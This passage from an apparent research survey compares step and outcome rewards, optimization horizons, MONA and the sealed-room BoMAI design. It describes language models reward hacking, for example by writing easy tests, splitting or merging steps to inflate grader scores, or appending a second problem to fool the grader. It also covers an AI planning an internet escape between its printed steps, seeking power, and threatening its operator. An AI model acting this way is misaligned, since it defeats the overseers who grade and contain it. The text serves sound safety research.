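None of this improvement came from a shorter horizon, because both rules look ahead to the end of the solution. Under the minimum rule, for example, a very poor score for line nine still lowers the credit for line one. The comparison therefore can't show whether one-step credit would have prevented the first collapse. It might not have, because a one-step learner would also be rewarded for writing planning steps that score well.

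The results of Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that summed scores need some check on the final answer. When they used the summed scores on every problem, the smaller model reached 34.0% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% when it was trained on final answers alone.

Sums have another weakness on tasks where a single mistake ruins the result. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, compares two objectives for a process with H steps, where r is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one:

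Number of valid steps: E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r(H) ]

All steps valid: E[ r₁ × r₂ × … × r(H) ]

If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being valid, the first objective, the sum, is 99 out of a possible 100. The second is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Emadi concludes that systems trained on the sum learn to produce work that is mostly correct but still invalid.

The figures alone don't establish this, because when steps are independent and equally reliable, making them more reliable improves both objectives. The two objectives conflict when a system can trade one kind of error for another. Suppose one policy always makes exactly one mistake in 100 steps, while another makes no mistakes half the time and ten mistakes the other half. The first has the higher average sum, with 99 valid steps against 95, but the second has the higher average product, because it produces a valid result half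 the time and the first never does.

But the product is harder to learn from. Let p be the chance that a step is valid. Under the same independence assumption, a small improvement in p changes the product by only pᴴ⁻¹ times as much as it changes the sum. For 100 steps at p = 0.95, this factor is about 0.006. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and gradually shifting weight to the product as the system improves. Neither objective is myopic, and under the product an error in the last step cancels the credit for all the steps before it.

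### When step rewards lead to the best outcome

Developers often add step feedback because they want good results at the end of a long task, which is nearly the opposite of wanting a short horizon. Emadi gives a theoretical reason for doing so. Suppose each step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps, leaving at most a fraction η of the evidence. After k steps, at most ηᵏ of the evidence remains in the outcome, and the number of outcomes needed to tell whether an early step was good grows exponentially with k. In one of his examples, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if it is 0.7. The result depends on this blurring. If different steps always lead to clearly different states, η can be 1 and no evidence is lost. Checking intermediate steps provides evidence closer to the steps being judged, while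 the goal can remain a valid result at the end.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, work out when maximizing step rewards also produces the best outcome. For each situation, they consider the actions that could lead to the highest total step reward from then on, with later rewards discounted if γ is below 1. Every policy that maximizes the step rewards also maximizes the outcome if and only if all of these actions are always among the best for the outcome. The guarantee fails if even one action that ties for the highest total step reward is worse for the outcome.

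This nearly restates the guarantee, but it shows that a designer doesn't have to make the step scores match the outcome numerically, and that a step with a low score can still be the right one. The paper says optimal behavior is "determined by cumulative action values, not isolated step scores."

One of their experiments comes close to testing the second premise directly, because it keeps the step rewards fixed and varies only γ. A small transformer has to identify a hidden target. It can use tools that give uncertain clues, each at a cost, until it answers or runs out of budget. The task is simple enough that the researchers can compute the best policy exactly. The reward for using a tool is the change in a verifier's confidence in the best current answer, minus a penalty for the cost.

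At γ = 0, the best policy under this reward is a known one-step rule that chooses tools as if the model had to answer immediately after the next clue. At γ = 1, the rewards telescope, and their expected sum equals the expected outcome minus a constant. Wu and colleagues trained models at ten values of γ, with five runs for each, and tested them in 1,024 situations where the one-step rule and the best policy choose different actions. The table covers seven of the ten values.

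| γ | Situations in which the step rewards fail to favor the best action | Choices that match the best policy | Choices that match the one-step rule | Average outcome reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,024 | 6.9% | 90.5% | 0.711 |
| 0.50 | 836 | 21.0% | 72.1% | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 482 | 49.0% | 42.4% | 0.737 |
| 0.85 | 164 | 76.7% | 17.5% | 0.744 |
| 0.90 | 58 | 84.3% | 11.4% | 0.748 |
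| 0.95 | 0 | 87.8% | 8.8% | 0.750 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0.750 |

The same step rewards produced some models that mostly followed the one-step rule and others that mostly followed the best long-term plan. At γ = 0.70 and 0.85, the models behaved most like a planner that looks two tool uses ahead. The average outcome changed much less than the choices, partly because the two rules disagree in all 1,024 situations used to measure the choices, while the average comes from complete runs of the task.

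The value of γ at which the step rewards become reliable also depends on which situations one checks. In a broader set of 4,096 situations, they still failed in 24 at γ = 0.95 and in 3 at γ = 0.98. They did not fail in any at γ = 0.99, but the smallest margin was so small that a numerical error could reverse it.

The longer horizon helps in this task because the summed step rewards match what the designer wants. In the test-writing example, the sum is higher for easy tests, so a longer horizon makes the result worse.

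Wu and colleagues also trained a model on the final outcome together with potential-based step rewards. It chose the best action in 87.9% of the 1,024 situations, compared with 88.7% for a model trained on the outcome alone and 11.4% for a model trained at γ = 0 on a slightly different version of the verifier's reward. When the researchers raised the number of remaining tool uses from two to four, without changing the actions available at that moment, the outcome-trained model's action probabilities shifted by 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.021 for the model trained at γ = 0.

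The difference between outcome training and one-step training appeared again when the researchers used a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters and described the tools in words. It persisted with descriptions the model had not seen in training. However, the prompts gave the model the exact probabilities for every tool, and the researchers wrote the verifier's scoring rule by hand. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, the scores came from a reward model that made mistakes, and the language model learned to exploit them.

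## Outcome rewards can have a short horizon

Outcome rewards don't have to reach far into the future either. The designer chooses which result to measure and when the episode ends. If the episode ends after one reply or one click, nothing that happens later affects training, even though nobody has judged how the system produced the result.

### Three short episodes

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about back pain. A rater reads the answer and gives it one score, and the episode ends. The outcome is the finished answer as the rater sees it. Training doesn't optimize for whether the user's back improves, whether they return with another question or how they rate the next answer. It can still reward flattery or false confidence, since these can raise the score immediately. But it doesn't reward the chatbot for worrying the user now to get a better rating on a later answer.

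A recommender that learns only from the next click shows an article, and the episode ends when the user clicks or moves on. The reward is based on what the user did, not on what anyone thought of the recommendation. It doesn't depend on whether the user regrets reading the article, returns the next day or gradually develops different interests. However, a longer horizon can easily return, as it did when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop to their simulated news recommender.

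The third case is a math answer that a program checks. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as an action. Every token earns 0 except the one that ends the answer, which earns 1 if the answer is correct. No reward is possible after that. If the model reaches a length limit without finishing, the program checks what the model has written so far. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer.

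The optimization doesn't take into account the next problem or what someone later does with the answer. But within the answer, the first token gets full credit for a reward that may come thousands of tokens later, so the horizon is short only if the whole answer counts as one step.

### Discounting a correct answer

Discounting can shorten the horizon within a single answer. By a common rule of thumb, the effective horizon for a discount factor γ is 1/(1 − γ) steps, the distance at which a reward has lost a little over 60% of its weight. With one token per step, that is 100 tokens at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 tokens at γ = 0.999.

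Suppose a model can either guess immediately and be right 60% of the time, or work for 500 tokens and always be right. With a per-token discount factor of γ = 0.999, working is worth 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.606, slightly more than the 0.6 for guessing. At γ = 0.99, working is worth less than 0.01, so training favors guessing.

Ayoub and colleagues wanted shorter answers without a loss of accuracy, so they kept γ very close to 1. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones, then for such values

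discounted return ≈ p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the part that depends on length shrinks toward zero. Saving tokens then can't make up for a loss of accuracy, but it still decides between equally accurate policies. The researchers prove that for any finite set of policies, there is a threshold below 1 such that, at any γ between the threshold and 1, the best policy has the highest accuracy in the set and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. The threshold depends on the problem and the set of policies, so in practice they looked for a good γ by trial and error.

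They trained four language models and discounted the correctness reward by a factor γ according to the number of reasoning tokens. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average token count fell from 218 to 170, with accuracy unchanged at 91.1%. On olympiad problems, the average for Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 1,060 tokens to 708, and its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. For each model and training set, the researchers reported the γ that gave the shortest answers among those that hadn't lowered accuracy in training. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists, but they don't establish that every γ close to 1 preserves accuracy.

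By the rule of thumb, these runs barely shortened the horizon. When the researchers varied γ for a smaller Qwen model, their strongest discount was 1 − γ = 0.0000005, which gives an effective horizon of two million tokens. The longest answer they allowed was 1,536 tokens, and a reward that far ahead keeps 99.9% of its weight. Such a weak discount acts like a tiny penalty per token. It probably matters at all because the training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and usually rescales the differences in reward by their spread. If all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of their lengths.

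A token discount depends on an answer's length, not its consequences, so it is not a safety measure. If a short output can fool the checking program, discounting rewards it more than an honest solution of 500 tokens. Ayoub and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the checker required or dropped zeros from long numbers.

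### An agent in a sealed room

For safety, it matters more which consequences can still affect the reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a theoretical agent whose design limits these consequences. They worry that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would take control of whatever provides its rewards and stop people from interfering, since this would earn it the maximum reward for the rest of its life. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), maximizes only the reward of its current episode.

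BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of these exchanges, m. At exchange j, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

E[ r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m) ]

The objective is the undiscounted return up to the end of the episode, excluding rewards from the next episode. If the operator presses the button to leave early, all remaining rewards in the episode are 0, and the door opens only after the episode has ended. The operator could grade every message, or could use outcome supervision by giving 0 until the last exchange and then grading the finished solution. The safety argument is the same in both cases.

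Suppose the operator asks for a new cancer treatment. The agent could hide something in its proposal that would give it control of a laboratory's computers once the staff follow the instructions. But the staff can follow them only after the operator has left the room, and by then the operator has given all the rewards for the episode. Controlling the laboratory would add nothing to the sum that the agent maximizes. If the agent maximized its rewards over all episodes, it would have a reason to try, because control of the laboratory might help it get higher rewards later. The argument therefore depends on both the room and the limited horizon.

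It also requires the agent to have the right beliefs, which it has to learn from experience. The agent could hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the second, it could be worthwhile for the agent to trick the operator into starting a process that changes the memory cell after the operator leaves.

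Cohen and colleagues penalize memory use to make the agent favor the first hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts observations and rewards. The program can use only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode, but any number between episodes. The agent initially weights each program in proportion to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, each extra cell divides the weight by ten. A program that lets outside events affect the current rewards must track those events during the episode, which should take extra memory. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can do this work between episodes.

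The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include a true description of the world. This requires so many hypotheses that nobody could run the agent in practice.
- Every sufficiently accurate program needs more memory than a true description if it lets the agent's actions affect the current episode's rewards through the outside world.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
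- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless programs approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof does not establish how long this takes. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post that invited criticism of the design, suggests that the agent is probably unambitious for its entire lifetime, but explains that the title says "asymptotically" because that is what the proof shows. Cohen and colleagues argue, with what they admit is hand-waving, that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

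The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. For each of ten simple simulated environments, with tasks such as balancing a pole or making a robot walk, Cohen and colleagues took the smallest neural network that scored above the median on a public leaderboard. Larger environments tended to have wider networks, with 8 to 24 units for the three smallest environments and 400 and 1,600 for the two largest. But the two largest are the same size by their measure, so size can't explain the fourfold difference between them. The proof also requires that a model of the room need more memory once it includes the outside world, and the comparison doesn't test that.

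If the seal fails, a short horizon may no longer help. Suppose the agent gets a message out ten minutes into a two-hour episode, and someone outside can change its rewards before it ends. Power over the outside world is now useful within the episode, so the agent has a reason to seek as much of it as it can use in the time left. It has this reason only if its influence outside the room can affect its rewards before the last one is given. Otherwise, that influence may still cause harm outside, but the agent gains nothing from it.

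Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, discuss a variant of the agent that gets more reward when the operator predicts future events better. They say that without the sealed room, this agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

Cohen and colleagues propose a room in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums in between and a metal cage around the outside to block radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If there is an unauthorized entry of air into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole setup. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

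Inside the room, the agent still has an incentive to produce solutions that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It might also threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent it from carrying out the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good answer to an open threat, but it doesn't cover harmful advice that the operator follows without realizing it. The agent would have no reason to either seek or avoid such harm.

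### A printed step is also an outcome

In both Karnofsky's version of process supervision and the sealed room, the system can think for a long time, and people grade its output before that output can affect the outside world. Yet the sealed room can be outcome supervision, because whether a setup counts as process or outcome supervision depends on the scale at which one looks.

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes again uses the example of cheaper lidar. The AI thinks and prints a first step, such as listing the technical approaches, then thinks again and prints the next step. Each printed step is the outcome of thinking that nobody sees, though the steps look like a process to someone who reads only them. From this point of view, Byrnes writes, calling the method process-based is "almost a shell game."

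Suppose the AI writes 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before it prints the third of fifty steps. A grader gives the printed step 0.9, and training reinforces everything that led to it. This is process supervision of the project, because the grader judged one step out of fifty, but it is outcome supervision of the hidden reasoning, because a single score for the result reinforces all 20,000 tokens. Similarly, the chatbot's rating is feedback on an outcome if the episode is a single answer, and feedback on a step if it is a ten-turn conversation.

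Changing the label doesn't change the training update, but it does affect which safety claims are justified. Judging the printed steps reveals little about the reasoning between them. Byrnes worries that the AI might plan an escape onto the internet between steps, then print a message meant to carry out the plan. Since Karnofsky's version doesn't limit this hidden thinking, Byrnes treats limiting it or making it readable as separate safeguards.

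### The four combinations

Researchers have tried all four combinations of step or outcome rewards with a short or long horizon. The table gives the unit in which each horizon is measured.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for steps | MONA: each step gets credit only for its own approval | Agrawal and colleagues: each step of a math solution gets credit for its own score and all later ones |
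| Reward for outcomes | Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, without the outer loop: each recommendation gets credit only for its own click | Ayoub and colleagues, without discounting: every token gets credit for the correct final answer |

The units matter because the last example would move to the short column if a whole answer counted as one step. The table also has no column for intermediate horizons, such as those from moderate discounting.

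The table also leaves out what the evaluator looks at. For example, a recommender could get its reward from an editor who predicts whether an article will still seem worthwhile to the user in a year. The horizon would be as short as with clicks, but training would favor very different articles. The table also doesn't show what a system can influence before its reward arrives, which the sealed room restricts, or how far ahead the trained system plans.

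## What judging each step contributes at any horizon

A grader who reads the steps learns things that the result doesn't show. The grader can notice that a right answer rests on a mistake, find the line where a solution went wrong, stop an action before it happens, or give feedback on work whose result nobody will see for decades. The grader can do all of this whether training optimizes over one step or a thousand. The horizon matters afterwards, when training uses the grades to assign credit.

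### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues asked a language model they had trained how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number. The answer, 12, is right, so checking only the final answer rewards this solution as much as one with sound reasoning.

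To find out how often this happens, the researchers measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong answer. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human raters, who checked 200 solutions with correct answers per model. Every model started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and wrote 96 solutions to each problem, from which either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

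| Training | What picks the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcing right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcing right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
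| Imitation, then reinforcement over whole solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement one line at a time | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, reinforcing right answers gave almost the same final-answer error as imitating human solutions, but a much higher trace error. It needed only one to four tokens of human labels per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. Someone who only wants answers can therefore save a lot of work by supervising outcomes, but a math tutor also needs the explanations to be right.

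Much of the improvement in trace error came from replacing the majority vote with a reward model, which did not involve the horizon. For the model that imitated human solutions, this cut trace error from 11.4% to about 4% without any reinforcement learning. Further training then brought it to 3.4% when done over whole solutions and 3.8% when done one line at a time, a difference well within the noise. These two runs used different reward models, so they do not isolate the effect of the horizon, but they give no sign that sound reasoning requires a short one.

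The low trace errors with the outcome-trained reward model were surprising because the model had learned only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to math, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other domains, bad behavior such as manipulating users can improve the measured result.

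### Finding the mistake

Step labels can show that a failed twenty-line solution is correct through line twelve and wrong at line thirteen, while an outcome label shows only that the solution failed. To focus their comparison on this difference, Lightman and colleagues used step labels only up to the first mistake. The two kinds of label then carry the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

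The best step-trained verifier in "Let's Verify Step by Step", built from GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome-trained verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science exams and math contests, the step-trained verifier reached 72.9%, the outcome-trained one 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

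The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, however. The outcome-trained one saw about ten times as many, while the other saw mostly wrong solutions that the team had selected because they looked convincing. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison with smaller verifiers that all learned from the same solutions. The large step-trained verifier replaced the human labelers, and the smaller ones learned from one of three kinds of labels:

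- the large verifier's judgment of each step
- the large verifier's judgment of the whole solution
- an automatic check of the final answer

Judging each step gave the best results at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Judging the whole solution came second, ahead of checking the answer, because the large verifier also rejects many solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The further gain from judging each step comes from knowing where the mistake is.

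Lightman and colleagues think they found a clearer advantage for process supervision than Uesato and colleagues did because they had far more step labels, covering 75,000 solutions instead of 1,560. They also conclude that it has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. Their experiments support the claim about performance, at least in math, but the claim about safety rests on the argument that step labels directly reward reasoning that people endorse.

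The team trained no policy, so the benefit of locating mistakes can't have come from a short horizon. But once a policy learns from the labels, a long horizon can obscure where the mistake is. Summing the step scores spreads the penalty for a mistake on line thirteen over the twelve good lines before it, while one-step credit keeps the penalty on line thirteen.

### Feedback before the result, or without one

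Ought's 2022 post argues that process supervision can work where outcome data is hard or impossible to get, such as in policy or in forecasts of a vaccine's effects over several decades. Its example is how archaeologists date the first stone tools. They estimate the tools' age from minerals that recorded the Earth's magnetic polarity when the surrounding sediment formed. Nobody can check the estimate by watching someone make the tools, so confidence in it has to come from the method.

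Outcome data is plentiful for tasks like keeping people engaged with videos or persuading them in short conversations. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that AI will therefore become good at these tasks well before it can help with long-term decisions. For questions whose outcomes take longer to appear, they suggest checking the system's work. For example, if a system reviews the evidence on iron supplements, a reviewer can check whether it found the relevant studies, whether those were randomized trials, and whether the participants resembled the person asking.

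Judging each step works with a short or a long horizon, because the grades don't depend on the final result. With a longer horizon, a step's full credit only has to wait for the grades of later steps. If a forecast takes five steps of one week each, the first step has its full credit after five weeks, even if the forecast is about the next thirty years.

Judging each step can stop a harmful action only if the judgment comes before the action. In the booking job, a manager who reads the bargaining email before it goes out can block the lie about a rival offer, but afterward can only mark the email down. The veto works at any discount factor, and would work even if the assistant never learned from it. The horizon does affect what the assistant learns, because training over a longer one can reward multi-step reward hacks that get past the manager.

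### What totals reveal about steps

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie examine whether outcome labels are inherently much harder to learn from, as the results of Lightman and colleagues might suggest. They study *offline* learning, where the system learns from a fixed set of past episodes. In the process version, the data includes the reward for each of the H steps in an episode. In the outcome version, it includes only their sum.

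How well a system can learn offline depends on *coverage*, or how well the data represents the behavior of the policy one wants to evaluate. One can measure coverage in two ways:

Step coverage: the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation to how often the data does

Episode coverage: the same ratio for complete sequences of situations and actions

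A lower ratio is better in both cases. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, earlier choices don't affect later situations, and the data comes from random choices. For a policy that always takes the better option, the step ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, which is 2. The episode ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million, because that sequence appears in the data about once in a million episodes.

Since an outcome label belongs to a complete episode, one might expect outcome supervision to need good episode coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that good step coverage is enough. Their method looks for the step rewards whose sums best fit the observed totals, then uses these estimates as if someone had provided step labels. If C is the step ratio, n the number of episodes and K the number of reward functions under consideration, the error in the estimated return of a policy is at most about

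H^(3/2) × √(C × log K / n)

leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence. The error grows with a power of H and not exponentially, which is what "no harder up to polynomial factors in the horizon" means. "Horizon" here is the number of steps in the episode.

A small example shows how totals can reveal the value of steps. Someone chooses A or B, then C or D, and sees only these totals:

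| | Then C | Then D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First A | 5 | 3 |
| First B | 4 | 2 |

A is worth one point more than B, and C is worth two points more than D, though nobody scored either step. Inferring these differences requires data in which the same later choice follows different earlier ones.

Language models often don't meet this requirement. If every token is a step and the situation is all the text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. The paper notes that step coverage is then essentially the same as episode coverage, which may be astronomically bad. Learning from step labels also needs step coverage, so the theorem still gives the two methods similar guarantees, but those guarantees may be weak.

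In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that learning from outcome labels is less efficient than learning from step rewards by one additional factor of H, and that no algorithm can avoid this. They also show that when a task succeeds only if every step is right, an offline learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, even with good step coverage.

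In *online* learning, the system collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give a method that learns efficiently from outcomes under fairly general conditions. But they also construct a problem with only two steps where learning from outcomes requires a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, the number of episodes grows only with the square of the number of features.

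These theorems are about how much data a learner needs, and they don't affect the safety argument for process supervision. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie assume that the outcome is the sum of the same true step rewards that a process grader would give. In the booking job, the final score would therefore include a deduction for the lie about the rival offer, even if nobody had read the email. A real company would more likely score the price of the room, so more data would only teach the assistant more reliably that lying raises its score.

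### Step labels without step labelers

Developers can also label steps automatically by having a model continue from each step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that if each step's reward is its *advantage*, maximizing the summed rewards leads to the same best policy as maximizing the outcome. A step's advantage is how much better it is than what the continuing policy would do on average from that point. Using the estimated future return itself as the step reward can lead to a worse policy. However, if the outcome reward favors a bad method, advantage rewards preserve that benefit, as potential-based reward shaping does.

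Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, get step labels differently, from a language model used as a verifier. The verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about them in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if that final judgment is right and 0 otherwise. The step marks don't affect the reward, but they can improve because checking the steps carefully helps the verifier judge the solution correctly.

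The researchers used about 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. They tested the verifier on ProcessBench, where it has to find the first wrong step in a math solution or recognize that there is none. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. An older 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from OpenAI's human step labels scored 56.5, though its weaker starting point probably explains part of that gap. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training.

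The written reasoning was essential. With a different 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, training added 13.9 points when the verifier reasoned first and 0.7 points when it gave only labels. Fan and colleagues explain when the method should work with an inequality about information:

what the reasoning reveals about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong final judgments − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the correct step labels are known

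In math, the last term is small because the validity of the steps nearly determines whether the answer is right. It is larger for AI agents, which may fail because they never took a necessary action, even if each step they took was reasonable. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the three models tested improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points at finding the first error.

One weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got better at judging outcomes while its step labels first improved and then got worse. The researchers suspect that it learned to tell that a solution was wrong without finding out why.

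The result makes usable step labels much cheaper in math, and developers can use these labels with any optimization horizon. It helps less when a forbidden method works. If a solution copies its answer from an answer key, the outcome label is still "correct", so training doesn't teach the verifier to mark the copying as invalid.

### Steps that only look good

Human graders miss mistakes too, even in grade school math. For the model that Uesato and colleagues trained only on right answers, trace error was 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake in a solution and 31.7% if one was enough. The problem gets worse when the work requires expertise. In their example of computer chip layouts, a program can measure power use and area, but a person grading the design steps needs detailed knowledge of chip design. A harmful step that looks ordinary to the grader gets a good grade immediately, so training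 reinforces it even at γ = 0.

Training a model on step scores can push it toward steps that score highly but are wrong. Agrawal and colleagues trained a model only on the scores of a process reward model, and the scores rose rapidly while the share of right answers stayed almost flat. One of the trained model's solutions was neatly structured and scored highly, but a basic reasoning error led to a wrong answer.

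A model can also exploit how its solution is divided into steps. If the reward is the share of correct steps, a solution with four correct steps and one wrong one scores 0.8. Splitting each correct step into four raises the score to 16/17, or about 0.94, without fixing the error. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this behavior. It also reports models merging all steps into one, as Cheng and colleagues saw, which scores 1 out of 1 under this reward. In other runs, models appended a second problem to their solutions. The reward model graded that problem instead of the assigned one and gave perfect scores, while accuracy on the assigned problem fell to nearly zero.

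A program that checks the steps is harder to fool than a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes checking every step against rules for the kind of input and output it should have. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also checks the reasons for a decision. Its models explain decisions that follow from rules written as code, so a program can determine exactly whether each reason they cite affected the decision, but few other tasks have exact rules for what counts as a good reason. Rewarding only the right decision stopped providing a useful signal after a few training steps.

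## What a short horizon contributes: the MONA method and its experiments

A grader who overlooks a harmful step may reward it at any horizon. Some harmful strategies, however, consist of steps that look acceptable individually and pay off only because an earlier step prepares a later one. With a short horizon, training does not reinforce the earlier step for the later payoff, even if no grader notices the strategy. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) on this idea and tested it in three settings. In their main experiments, they kept the step rewards the same and changed only the horizon, so differences in the results come from the horizon and not from what the grader looked at.

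### Hacks in one step and across several

Reward hacks can take one step or several. In a *single-step hack*, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user's false belief because people rate agreement highly. In a *multi-step hack*, such as writing easy tests so that the code will pass them, the high return requires at least two steps.

Farquhar and colleagues worry more about multi-step hacks. An agent with several steps has more strategies to choose from, and it can use an early step to weaken the checks on a later one. It can also move into situations that people have never experienced, where graders have little basis for judging what it does. On Filan's podcast AXRP, David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, suggested that people in an unfamiliar situation may trust the numerical reward more than their own understanding.

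In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues name two key assumptions. One is that people can evaluate single actions more easily than long sequences. The other is that single-step hacks are typically less dangerous than multi-step ones, partly because designers can choose steps small enough to have limited effects. Both assumptions are plausible, but the experiments don't test them.

Developers usually fix a reward hack by noticing the bad behavior and changing the reward function to stop rewarding it. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks that nobody detects, which developers can't fix this way.

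### Where the foresight comes from

Training can take the future into account in two ways, which the blog post calls foresight via reward and foresight via optimization. With foresight via reward, the people who set the rewards give higher rewards to actions they expect to be useful later. With foresight via optimization, training credits an action with the rewards that actually follow it. Reinforcement learning gets most of its power from foresight via optimization, which can discover strategies nobody predicted.

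MONA relies on foresight via reward alone. In a situation s, training favors the action a that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the action. The *approval* rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task. In the booking job, the emails to three venues might earn an immediate reward of 0, because the company doesn't have a room yet, and an approval of 0.8, because the manager expects comparing offers to help. If one venue then offers a large discount, the score for the emails is still 0.8.

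An agent can learn a plan with many steps this way, as long as the overseer sees a reason for each step. A benefit that the overseer doesn't foresee adds nothing to a step's score, so the overseer doesn't have to recognize a hack. Lindner told Filan that preparation for a hack will often look strange, and that scoring it lower than an ordinary step is enough to keep training from favoring it.

MONA requires only a small change to the training code. The agent still works through the whole task. Afterwards, the developers split the record of the run into one-step episodes, add the approval to the reward if it isn't already included, and update the policy as usual.

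The idea behind MONA predates the name. In a comment on the blog post, Byrnes asked whether MONA was the proposal Karnofsky had explained to him, and the team confirmed it was. According to Lindner, the project began as a study of process supervision, but by the time of the interview that term usually no longer implied a short horizon.

### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about *causal influence diagrams*. Such a diagram has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects, and marks the agent's decision and the rewards the agent is trying to maximize. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could get more of these rewards by controlling that thing directly. This is the case if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to one of these rewards.

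For an action at step i, they prove the following:

- An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over the state at step i, all later states, and all rewards from step i onward.
- A MONA agent has a control incentive over the state at step i and over the immediate reward and approval for that step, but not over any later state or reward.

The proof consists of following the arrows. The action at step i affects the present state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state also affects the reward at its own step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all these rewards count, so every later state lies on a path from the action to something the agent is trying to maximize. Under MONA, the arrows between states remain because the action still affects later states. But no reward after step i counts for this action, so the paths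 through later states don't lead to anything the agent is trying to maximize.

In the test-writing example, the program's score therefore gives a MONA agent no reason to write easy tests.

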